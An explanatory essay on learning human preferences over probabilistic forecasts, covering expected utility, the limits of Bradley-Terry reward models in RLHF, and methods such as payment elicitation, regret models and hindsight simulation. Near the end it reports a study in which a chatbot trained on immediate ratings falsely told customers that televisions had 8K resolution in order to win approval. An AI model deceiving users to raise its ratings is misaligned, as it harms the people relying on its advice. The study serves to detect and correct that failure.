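# Learning human preferences over probabilistic forecasts for AI decision support

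## Why a ranking of certain outcomes does not settle a choice between forecasts

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that uses people's choices and judgements to model what they want. An AI system that advises people, or acts for them, uses such a model to decide which action to recommend. It usually also has a forecast, which is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Decision theorists call this a lottery. The data used to build the preference model tend to be simpler. People compare two chatbot answers, two driving routes or two states of health, and judge each as if it were certain to happen. A scenario is a single outcome presented or treated as certain in this way.

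A person's complete ranking of scenarios may not determine which of two forecasts they would choose. Decision theorists had explained why by the mid-twentieth century.

### One ranking, two choices

Suppose a shop keeps its stock in a basement, and an AI assistant is in charge of the building on a night of heavy rain. The assistant can tell the night staff to rush the stock upstairs, but they will break some of it, so moderate damage is certain. If the assistant does nothing, the basement stays dry with probability 0.7 and there is no damage, or it floods with probability 0.3 and the damage is severe. Two possible owners of the shop, Ana and Ben, both rank no damage above moderate damage, and moderate damage above severe damage.

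A value function puts such a ranking into numbers. It gives each outcome $x$ a number $v(x)$, so that $v(x) \ge v(y)$ exactly when the person likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. The numbers 3, 2, 1 will do for both owners, and so will 100, 2, 1. A utility function has to meet a harder condition: its probability-weighted average must put whole forecasts in the order in which the person would choose them. For a forecast $L$ that gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, this average is the expected utility:

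$$EU(L) = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Suppose Ana and Ben have the following utilities. The last two columns hold the expected utility of each action.

| | No damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage | Precaution | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for both owners. Ana wants the precaution and Ben does not, even though they rank the certain outcomes in the same order. *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* (2025), a paper on voting, has a table showing a similar reversal. It compares an equal chance of each of three outcomes with getting the middle one for certain. Utilities of (1, 0.2, 0) favour the gamble by 0.4 to 0.2, while utilities of (1, 0.8, 0) favour the certain outcome by 0.8 to 0.6.

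The number in the middle has an exact meaning. Abbas (2018), in *Preference, Value, and Utility*, a textbook chapter on decision analysis, defines the utility of an in-between outcome as an indifference probability. Ana finds moderate damage exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.9 chance of no damage and a 0.1 chance of severe damage. Ben would already swap moderate damage for a gamble with slightly more than a 0.3 chance of no damage. So the information that the ranking lacks comes from a question about a forecast. (It is not a measure of happiness, as Abbas has his imaginary instructor tell a student rather firmly.)

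The value of $u(\text{moderate})$ also determines when each owner wants the assistant to act. If the flood has probability $q$, doing nothing is worth $1-q$, so the precaution is better whenever $q > 1 - u(\text{moderate})$. This cutoff is the person's decision threshold, the probability of an event above which they prefer to act. Ana's is 0.1 and Ben's is 0.7. If the flood risk is 0.05 or 0.8, they would give the same instruction, so an assistant that mistook one for the other would do no harm. Between the two thresholds, Ana would want the precaution and Ben would not, so the same mistake would lead the assistant to make the wrong choice.

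A ranking does settle some choices between forecasts. With only two possible outcomes, rankings and expected-utility preferences coincide, as *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) notes, because a person can only prefer one outcome, prefer the other or be indifferent. If the stock could only be safe or ruined, the assistant would minimise the chance of ruin. With three or more outcomes, a ranking still suffices when one forecast stochastically dominates the other. By the standard definition, given in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* (2026), the dominating forecast has at least as much expected utility under every utility function that fits the ranking. Suppose sandbags would give no damage with probability 0.8, moderate damage with 0.1 and severe damage with 0.1. Ana scores them at 0.89 and Ben at 0.83, both above the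 0.7 for doing nothing, and any other owner with the same ranking would agree. Carrying the stock upstairs does not dominate doing nothing, because it rules out the best outcome as well as the worst.

### Shortcuts that avoid the utilities

A planner can avoid the need for utilities by replacing each forecast with its most probable outcome. Doing nothing then becomes "no damage" and the precaution stays "moderate damage", so the planner follows the ranking and chooses doing nothing for both Ana and Ben. This matches Ben's preference only by luck. Ana loses 0.2 on her scale, which for her is as bad as shifting 20 percentage points of probability from no damage to severe damage. In this problem the planner in effect uses a flood-risk threshold of 0.5 for everybody. At a risk of 0.6 it would order the stock upstairs, even though Ben would prefer to do nothing.

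*Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice* presents a more considered version of this shortcut. It replaces each lottery with a representative outcome, but a parameter determines which outcome that is, and different settings can model different attitudes to risk. With a cautious setting, severe damage would represent the option of doing nothing, and Ana would get her precaution. But somebody would have to know that Ana needs the cautious setting and Ben does not, which cannot be inferred from the ranking they share.

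Other rules that use only ranks have the same problem. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of slides on utility theory, covers two rules for when no probabilities are available. Maximin selects the action with the best worst outcome, and maximax selects the action with the best best outcome. Maximin selects the precaution for both owners even if the flood risk is one in a million, while maximax selects doing nothing for both even if a flood is nearly certain. A planner might instead pick the forecast that is more likely to turn out better than its rival. That again means doing nothing, because a dry basement is better than moderate damage and has a probability of 0.7. *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility* notes that, with four or more outcomes, this rule can also favour forecast A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though the ranking of outcomes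 is consistent.

Averaging the numbers of a rank-only value function is no more reliable, because the recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. If the three levels of damage have values of 2, 1 and 0, doing nothing averages 1.4 and the precaution averages 1, so doing nothing scores higher. If the values are 10, 9 and 0, doing nothing averages 7 and the precaution averages 9, so the precaution scores higher, even though both sets of numbers express the same ranking.

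A related error is to score the average outcome instead of averaging the scores. Suppose moderate damage costs 4,000 euros and severe damage costs 10,000. Doing nothing then costs 3,000 euros on average. A certain loss of 3,000 is better than a certain loss of 4,000, so a planner that scores the average will do nothing for every shop owner. On Ana's scale, it scores doing nothing above 0.9, since she would rather lose 3,000 than 4,000. The correct score is 0.7. If the planner does nothing, Ana will lose either nothing or 10,000 euros, and she minds the large loss far out of proportion to its size.

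How far a person's choice between forecasts departs from what average outcomes alone would recommend is that person's attitude to risk. The certainty equivalent expresses it in the units of the outcome. This is the certain outcome that the person finds exactly as good as the forecast:

$$CE(L) = u^{-1}\big(EU(L)\big)$$

If utility is linear between the three amounts in the example, Ana finds doing nothing as bad as a certain loss of about 5,300 euros, and Ben finds it as bad as a certain loss of about 1,700. The average loss is 3,000 euros for both. Ana is risk-averse and would pay well over the average loss to remove the risk, so 4,000 euros is a good price to her. Ben is risk-seeking. Most people are risk-averse about gains. In a typical example from the University of Toronto slides, many people would swap an even chance of 200,000 dollars or nothing for a certain 40,000 dollars or so,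 which is less than half the average gain.

### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

Averaging utilities still needs a justification. The standard one comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 stated conditions on a person's preferences among forecasts under which such an average must exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four such conditions.

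Completeness means that, for any two forecasts, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The usual defence of transitivity is that someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with and less money.

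Continuity is the assumption that if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. The probability of A in that mixture then measures where B lies between them. Some people object to continuity because they think no chance of death is small enough to accept for ten dollars, but they accept a small chance of death when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note they have dropped.

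Independence is the most important assumption. If two forecasts share a part, that part should not affect the choice between them. For example, the basement might also face a danger that the assistant cannot influence, a 0.2 probability that the roof gives way and ruins the stock, wherever it stands. Ana preferred the precaution before she heard about the roof. By independence, she must still prefer it, and it still has the higher expected utility for her (0.72 against 0.56).

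The economist Maurice Allais found a case in which independence conflicts with intuition. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. The first option pays 2,400 dollars on every ticket. The second pays nothing on ticket 1, 2,500 dollars on tickets 2 to 34, and 2,400 dollars on the rest. Suppose both options are changed so that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing. Those tickets still pay the same under both options, so independence requires anyone who chose the first option before the change to choose it again. Many people switch to the second, and do not feel foolish for doing so.

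The theorem runs in both directions. A person's preferences meet the four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces them. (It also needs the person to treat a gamble whose prizes are gambles as equal to the single gamble it boils down to.) And the function is unique except for its zero and its unit. If $u$ works, the only others that work are

$$u' = a\,u + b, \qquad a > 0.$$

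Because the probabilities sum to one, the expected value of $u'$ is $a \cdot EU + b$, which puts all forecasts in the same order as before. Ana's utilities could therefore be (100, 90, 0) instead of (1, 0.9, 0) without affecting her choices between forecasts. Changing them to (1, 0.3, 0) is an increasing transformation, so it preserves her ranking of the certain outcomes, but it gives her Ben's utilities and can change how she orders forecasts. Ana's and Ben's utilities are therefore not identified, in the econometric sense that even unlimited ranking data would not determine them.

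The theorem also does not put the two owners on a common scale. Ana's 0.9 and Ben's 0.3 place moderate damage between each owner's own best and worst outcomes, so we cannot tell from them whether a flood would be worse for Ana or for Ben.

### Strength of preference

People can often say how strongly they prefer one certain outcome to another, but that information does not by itself settle a choice between forecasts. *‘Utilite cardinale’ dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, by Bouyssou and Vansnick, treats strength of preference as a separate kind of scale, a function $v$ for which $v(x) - v(y) \ge v(z) - v(w)$ exactly when the step from $y$ to $x$ matters to the person at least as much as the step from $w$ to $z$. If the outcomes are varied enough, this scale is unique up to its zero and unit, as a utility function is. But it represents judgements about certain outcomes, while a utility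 function represents choices between forecasts. The two coincide only under an extra condition on how the person treats risk, so converting one into the other takes more evidence.

Abbas uses "value" to mean worth in money, and illustrates the point with a house-buying example. A client tells her agent that house A is worth 1 million dollars to her, house B 600,000 and house C 400,000. The agent can now handle any fixed offer. Then a seller proposes to swap house A for an investment that pays either 3 million or 100,000 dollars with equal probability. The average payoff is 1.55 million, more than the house is worth to her, but the agent still cannot answer because he does not know how much risk she is willing to bear. If he also knows that she is indifferent between the house and the same investment with a 0.7 chance of paying 3 million, he can decline the swap, and he can accept if the chance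 rises to 0.9.

### The pairwise comparison model

AI developers seldom ask anyone for an indifference probability. They collect comparisons and fit the pairwise comparison model, better known as the Bradley-Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to a later formal treatment by Bradley and Terry in 1952. Every item has a score $s$, and the probability that a person picks A over B is a logistic function of the difference:

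$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three gives 0.95. To fit the model is to look for the scores under which the observed choices are most probable. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that people chose $i$ over $j$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\ell(s) = \sum_{i \neq j} c_{ij} \log \sigma(s_i - s_j).$$

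This problem is convex, so a computer will not get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best overall. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing. *Machine Learning Model for Sparse PCM Completion* (2026) mentions the usual remedy of making the scores sum to zero. For chatbots, a neural network called a reward model computes the score from the text of the question and the answer. It is trained to minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{winner}} - r_{\text{loser}})$ over pairs of answers, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes as the default objective for training reward models.

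The gaps between fitted scores come from how consistently people choose, though they make the scores look like more than a ranking. On one reading of the model, every comparison adds a random disturbance to each score and the person picks whichever total is higher, so items with close scores often change places. Suppose that in a survey about the basement, 73 of 100 answers put no damage above moderate damage, and 95 of 100 put moderate above severe. The model then places moderate damage about 0.75 of the way up from severe to no damage. A planner that treated this figure as a utility would order the precaution, because 0.75 is higher than the 0.7 for doing nothing. If 88 answers had put moderate above severe instead of 95, the figure would be 0.67 and the planner would do nothing. Those seven answers would reverse the advice even though no respondent had said anything about risk. If all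 the answers agree, as Ana's and Ben's would if they never slipped, the best-fitting gaps grow without limit and the data do not determine the spacing.

The model has weaknesses even when outcomes are certain. It assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single number describes each item, that only differences between these numbers matter, and that the particular annotator has no effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and adds that real data often violate them. Fang and colleagues point to rock-paper-scissors, where no set of scores can reproduce who beats whom. The problem with forecasts would remain even if every assumption held.

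Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, that the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem in principle allows designers to compress preferences into one number. He doubts that its assumptions hold in practice, since preferences drift and depend on how a screen displays the options. A simpler problem is that the theorem starts from preferences among forecasts, and a comparison of two finished answers is not such a preference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method of training language models on such comparisons alone can always select the model people would most prefer.

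### Values, beliefs and risk in a single choice

Asking people about forecasts, or watching them decide under uncertainty, supplies the missing information, but their answers and choices also depend on what they believe and how they treat risk. Suppose the assistant sees an owner leave the stock in the basement on a night when its own forecast gives a flood a probability of 0.3. The owner may be like Ben. Or she may have Ana's utilities and believe that the flood risk is 0.05, in which case doing nothing is worth 0.95 to her and beats the precaution at 0.9. She may also accept the figure of 0.3 but give it too little weight when she chooses. One choice cannot show which explanation is right, and the explanations call for different advice. An owner with a false belief about the weather needs better information, while one who has deliberately chosen to gamble with her own stock does not.

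How much people value outcomes is hard to separate from their attitude to risk, even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Bouyssou and Vansnick compare 500,000 francs for certain with an even chance of 1.5 million or nothing, and say they would take the 500,000, although the gamble is worth 750,000 on average. They may dislike risk, but if 1.5 million francs would please them less than twice as much as 500,000, they would turn the gamble down even without disliking risk. Allais argued at a Paris conference in 1952 that a theory of risky choice has to distinguish the psychological value of the outcomes, any distortion of the probabilities, the average of that value, and its spread around the average. Some defenders of expected utility, including the statistician Leonard Savage, replied that nobody could measure psychological value without reference to risk. Others replied that the utility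 function already includes the attitude to the spread, so it need not match a scale of psychological value.

On that second view, which fits the definitions above, a utility function is enough to choose for a person whose preferences meet the axioms, but it does not show why the person is cautious. The axioms may also rule out some reasonable kinds of caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to expected utility theory.

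Beliefs are easier to isolate, at least in theory. Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among a rich enough set of actions meet his axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities and a utility function, the latter again up to its zero and unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a choice between winning a prize if one event happens and winning the same prize if another does. The choice shows which event the person thinks is more likely, whatever the prize is worth to her. The assistant could ask the owner whether she would rather win a prize if there is a flood tonight or if she draws a red ball from a bag of ten balls, three of them red. If she picks the bag without hesitation, she does not believe the forecast, and the assistant should not interpret her decision about the stock as if she did.

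## Chatbots and game-playing agents trained on comparisons of single results

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because it draws its words at random from a probability distribution. A developer who chooses between two versions of a chatbot cannot be certain which questions users will ask or which answers they will get, so the developer is choosing between forecasts.

The usual training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The developer collects questions, which the field calls prompts, has a language model write two answers to each, and fits a reward model to annotators' choices between them. Every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ then has a score $\hat r(x,y)$. In the last step, an algorithm adjusts the language model to make its average score as high as possible. If $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the language model gives answer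 $y$ to prompt $x$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\hat r(x,y).$$

The algorithm searches only among models that stay fairly close to the one it started with.

This sum has the same form as expected utility, so it would identify the right model if $\hat r$ were a utility function. But nobody asked the annotators whether a chatbot that gives excellent advice nine times out of ten and dangerous advice once is better than one whose advice is always adequate.

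Developers of robots and game-playing agents follow similar steps. The annotator watches two short clips of behaviour, called partial trajectories, and picks one. The reward model gives each step of a clip a reward, and developers usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger total. The agent then learns to maximise its expected total reward, averaged over the possible outcomes of its actions.

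### Why more comparisons do not help

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, proves that comparisons of answers cannot always lead to the preferred model. Suppose two models differ only on two prompts, with model 1 giving the better answer to the first and model 2 giving the better answer to the second. Two developers agree on which answers are better, but one cares more about the first prompt and prefers model 1 overall, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their comparisons of answers will be identical, however many they make. A training method that uses only these comparisons must select the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model.

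In the paper's example, model A removes a dangerous error from a medical answer, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B is slightly better on two other prompts, by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is far better overall.

Whitfill and Slocum show that the trade-offs between prompts in the proof have the same mathematics as a choice under uncertainty. A prompt corresponds to a state of the world that the developer does not control, like the weather in the basement example, and a model corresponds to an action whose result depends on that state. If the developer's preferences among models meet the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, a score summed over prompts and answers can reproduce those preferences. The score's zero can differ between prompts, but its unit must be the same for all of them, and comparisons within each prompt do not reveal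 a common unit.

The theorem shows that no method always succeeds, but not how often the usual methods fail. Comparisons are enough if one model is at least as good as the others on every prompt. To check whether real training involves trade-offs, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began, meaning the model had become worse at favouring the preferred answer. Training therefore traded performance on some prompts for performance on others, though the data didn't show which prompts mattered more.

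### What people's inconsistencies reveal

The pairwise comparison model infers the strengths of preference in the reward model from how consistently people choose, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that consistency is a poor measure of importance. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and correct health information to dangerous misinformation. If the same percentage of people prefer the better answer in both cases, the model gives both improvements the same size. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two answers, so nobody observes these percentages directly.

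Noisy choices can still carry some information about the strength of a preference if the model is right about how people make mistakes. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) notes that under this assumption even comparisons of short clips can identify what a person wants. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that if people always pick the clip with the larger total reward, their choices may not identify a reward function that leads to the right behaviour. The method therefore needs people to make mistakes that follow the assumed pattern.

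Even then, large differences are hard to measure. A gap of 4.6 points means that people choose the better answer 99% of the time, and a gap of 6.9 points means 99.9%. In a hundred comparisons, people would be expected to choose the worse answer once in the first case and most likely never in the second. A developer would need thousands of repetitions to tell the two gaps apart reliably. When outcomes are improbable, the size of the gap matters most for those far down the scale, such as dangerous advice.

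People tend to answer faster when their preference is strong, so response times might also help show how strong it is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same kind of problem as the shop owners in the previous section, a choice between a safe action and a risky one that is occasionally catastrophic. Because some annotators are quicker than others, the method ranks each annotator's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger gaps in reward between the two options. It does not require a formula for converting seconds into strength of preference. In tests with artificial preferences and simulated response times, it matched the standard model with 61 to 83% of the data.

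Those tests show that the method can use the signal when it is present, but they don't show whether people respond faster to more important differences. An annotator may spot a spelling error at once and need a minute to notice a wrong dose, so the response times would rank the spelling error as more important.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum suggest asking for the strength directly. They show a labeler two answers and ask for the largest amount that he or she would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. If $w_i$ is the stated payment for replacing answer $y_i$ with $y'_i$, the reward model minimises

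$$\sum_i \big(\hat r(x_i,y'_i)-\hat r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2.$$

A five-point gap in the scores then represents an improvement worth five times as much as a one-point gap. With enough such data, and under assumptions we return to below, maximising the average score has been proven to always select the preferred model.

Five labelers gave more than 25,000 judgements on conversations from two public datasets, and reported that naming an amount made each judgement roughly 6 to 10% slower. The amounts look sensible in the paper's two examples. The higher amount, 6.34, is for a question about data structures where the worse response was a spreadsheet error message. The lower amount, 0.13, is for two acceptable explanations of the term "nuclear family".

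A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with a squared error 56% lower than a model trained on comparisons alone. Whitfill and Slocum take this as evidence that the payments contain information that the comparisons lack. That is plausible, but the test favoured the first model because only it was trained to predict payments. Training on squared error also teaches a model to avoid extreme predictions, which lowers the error even if the payments are mostly noise.

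Their most direct test avoids this problem. They built pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model they preferred overall. Training on payments favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, and training on comparisons did so in 83%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%, with ties counted as correct. This is a small but real demonstration that the payments help with the trade-offs in the theorem.

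The results from full-scale training are less clear. With artificial preferences from an existing reward model, training on strengths produced a 50% higher average reward than training on comparisons, but those strengths were exact, which human ones would not be. With real payments, the models trained on payments and on comparisons gave the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%), or 56.7% and 52.8% when weighted by payment. The payment-trained model did better when answers differed in substance and worse when they differed in style, as one would hope if the payments directed training towards important errors. On Arena-Hard, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4, the payment-trained model won 5.9% of the time and the comparison-trained model 3.8%. The size of the advantage also depended heavily on a setting that controls how much training can change the model.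 The payment-trained model gave the preferred answer 65% of the time against 50% at one value of this setting, while both models gave it 34% of the time at another.

The data also have limits. The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental research that found little difference between stated and real payments, but that research did not concern chatbot answers. There were only five labelers, each training example came from only one of them, and they agreed with each other on about 67% of a separate set. Dividing each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation puts the five on a similar scale, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care. The theorem is about the preferences of a single developer, who may weigh errors differently from the labelers.

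The labelers said what they would pay for a guaranteed improvement. To treat those amounts as utilities, Whitfill and Slocum also assume that utility rises linearly with money, an assumption that matters most for choices under uncertainty. It implies that someone who would pay 5 dollars for one improvement and 1 dollar for another finds a one-in-five chance of the first exactly as good as the second for certain. Nobody asked the labelers whether they did, and, as in the house-buying example, it cannot be inferred from the amounts alone. The paper lists ratings inferred from lottery choices as future work, and those would test the assumption.

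(The paper also argues that the payments do not follow the bell-like logistic curve that the pairwise comparison model implies. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The model assumes a logistic curve for random slips on the same pair of answers, and says nothing about how strengths vary from one pair to another.)

### Good decisions and good luck

Clips of behaviour raise another difficulty, because each clip shows only one possible outcome. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 dollars and has a one in a hundred chance of paying 100 dollars, so buying it loses a dollar on average. An annotator compares a clip of someone buying a ticket and winning with a clip of someone choosing not to buy one. She may prefer the first because the buyer ends up 98 dollars richer, or the second because not buying was the better decision.

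Training a reward model on her choice requires assuming either that she judges outcomes or that she judges decisions. If the assumption is that she judges outcomes, but she chose the passer-by for his good sense, the model will learn that she prefers nothing to 98 dollars. If the assumption is that she judges decisions, but she chose the winner for his money, the model will learn that the ticket was worth buying. Given the true odds, that would require a win to be worth far more to her than it is.

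Pitis (2019) describes the problem in general terms in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*. By the time a judge sees a complete trajectory, its chance events have already happened. If the agent risked entering a dangerous area but happened not to, the judge has to guess what it would have done there. It is also unclear whether she should count what could have happened or only what did. Without a rule for this, she might prefer A to B on one occasion and B to A on another.

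Pitis proposes comparing prospects instead. A prospect is a starting situation together with a policy, a complete plan for how the agent will act from then on. It leaves all uncertainty unresolved, so it is a forecast in the sense used here, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies to preferences among lotteries over prospects. But Pitis concedes that people have no obvious way in practice to express preferences between things so abstract.

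Knox and colleagues kept the clips and changed the assumption about how people judge them. On their account, people prefer the clip with less regret, where regret is the value lost by taking the chosen action instead of the best available one. Let $V^*(s_t)$ be the total reward that an agent in situation $s_t$ can expect if it acts as well as possible from then on, and let $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ be the total it can expect if it first takes action $a_t$. The regret of a clip is

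$$\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Both terms are expectations, so regret does not depend on luck. Buying the ticket has a regret of 1 dollar whether it wins or loses, and walking past has a regret of zero.

Regret also explains some judgements that don't involve luck. In one of the paper's examples, a clip ends with a car speeding towards a brick wall, while in another clip a car escapes a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car has not yet hit anything, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

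The 2022 study tested the idea on people who compared routes in a delivery game on a grid. Regret predicted their choices better than total reward did, and agents trained on the assumption that people choose by regret behaved more as people wanted. But the game involved no chance, and for games that did, Knox and colleagues used preferences generated by a computer program, so they could not tell whether people judge decisions or luck. They suspected that people can do either, and that training or the design of the screen can influence which one they do.

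### Teaching people how to judge

Several of the same researchers later tested that suspicion in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). They used the delivery game again and tried to make people's judgements fit whichever assumption the reward model would make. They taught every participant the same scoring rules, so that the goal was fixed and only the way of judging could vary.

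In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed either the total reward or the regret of each clip. Participants' choices moved clearly towards the displayed number, although nobody told them to use it. This method cannot work in practice, because someone who could compute those numbers would already know what people want. In the second experiment, the researchers taught ten people per group to work out one of the two numbers themselves, and their choices again moved clearly in the intended direction. Other participants had the same lessons and then judged a different game with a spaceship. The lessons on total reward carried over to that game, but those on regret did not. The researchers suspect fatigue, since regret takes more effort to compute. Untaught participants' choices in that game were also fairly close to the regret model, which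 left less room for improvement.

Changing only the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices significantly towards total reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?"

Only the last experiment involved chance. It added tunnels that send the vehicle to a random tunnel elsewhere on the board, so entering one is a good choice far from the goal but a bad one close to it. In such a game, regret differs from a measure that includes luck, which is the reward collected in the clip plus the change in the reward the vehicle can expect afterwards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to steer ten people towards regret and another ten towards the measure that includes luck, again by changing the wording of the question. Neither group moved significantly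 towards its intended measure. The question meant to make people consider luck, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", moved them significantly towards regret instead.

This evidence is weak because each group had only ten people. The significance tests overstate its strength because they compare individual judgements, and each person made many. Still, it shows that a developer cannot assume a question about preferences will make people count luck, or ignore it, as intended.

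It is also not enough for people's choices to fit the assumption. The people whom the researchers had taught to judge by total reward in the delivery game did so consistently, yet agents trained on their choices did comparatively poorly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to judgements of total reward, which may not identify the reward function. They suggest collecting both kinds of judgement, since judgements of total reward show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while the other kind shows that buying the ticket was a mistake.

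### The forecast inside a judgement

When a clip stops before the end of the story, the judge has to imagine the rest. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the treasure, and another shows it taking one step the other way. Most people would choose the first. But someone who believes that the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure, would choose the second, even though they also want the robot to reach the treasure. Similarly, someone who only cares about winning at chess will often prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen, and an agent could wrongly learn from this that capturing queens is the goal.

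The regret model handles this badly if the judge is mistaken. Suppose the person believes in the shortcut and the agent knows that it does not exist. If the agent assumes that the person judges decisions correctly, it can explain her choice only by supposing that there is something valuable on the left. Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by the rewards in it plus the judge's own estimate of what will follow:

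$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T).$$

Here $V(s_T)$ is the future reward that the judge expects from the situation where the clip ends, and this expectation may be wrong. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ together from the choices. It then keeps $r$, which represents the goal, and can discard $V$, which contains the beliefs.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It assumes that the person compares complete futures by expected total reward, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the forecast she imagines following from it. So when she compares two clips, she is comparing two forecasts, but the probabilities in them are her own and nobody else sees them. Any $r$ and $V$ that fit all her comparisons of clips then yield an $r$ that also represents her preferences among forecasts.

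Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The judges' choices differed, but the learner recovered the same goal from both. Even on this small grid, it needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended on the same square, because the judge's forecast is then the same for both and cancels out.

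The judges in this test followed the formula exactly, apart from random errors of the assumed kind, and real people may not. The theorem also requires the judge to believe that nothing in a clip has a permanent effect on the long run, which excludes some of the irreversible disasters that make people cautious. It further assumes that frequency and probability are interchangeable. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a long clip can replace a lottery, with the share of time spent in each situation serving as its probability. But a person may accept a robot that stumbles on a tenth of its steps and still reject a one-in-ten chance that it falls down the stairs and never gets up.

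### Feedback after simulated consequences

An alternative is to let judges see what happens next. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that this matters especially for chatbots that give advice, because the advice shapes the user's forecast. If users rate a conversation as soon as it ends, a chatbot can earn a good rating by making them too optimistic about a purchase. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a second model simulates what the user does and how it turns out, and the judge rates the conversation after seeing the outcome. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot gains nothing by misdescribing the product, as long as the simulation does not depend on what the chatbot told the user about it.

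They tried this in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and must ask the chatbot about three options. Only the chatbot can see all the features. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the customer, buying an unsuitable product is worth −1, and buying a suitable one is worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations, giving 11,000 comparisons for each task. The chatbots being trained were two smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

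As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the true value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When it trained on hindsight ratings instead, satisfaction and true value rose together, and the chatbot admitted that no option was suitable. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and course advice.

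Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots and rate the service from 1 to 5, once after deciding and again after learning whether the product met their requirement. The regret rate in the last row refers to regret in the everyday sense and is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
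| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first row matters most to anyone who relies on immediate ratings, because people could not tell the two chatbots apart until they saw the consequences. The study has a clear measure of success and real users, but a language model made the judgements used in training, and both chatbots were already small when the study appeared.

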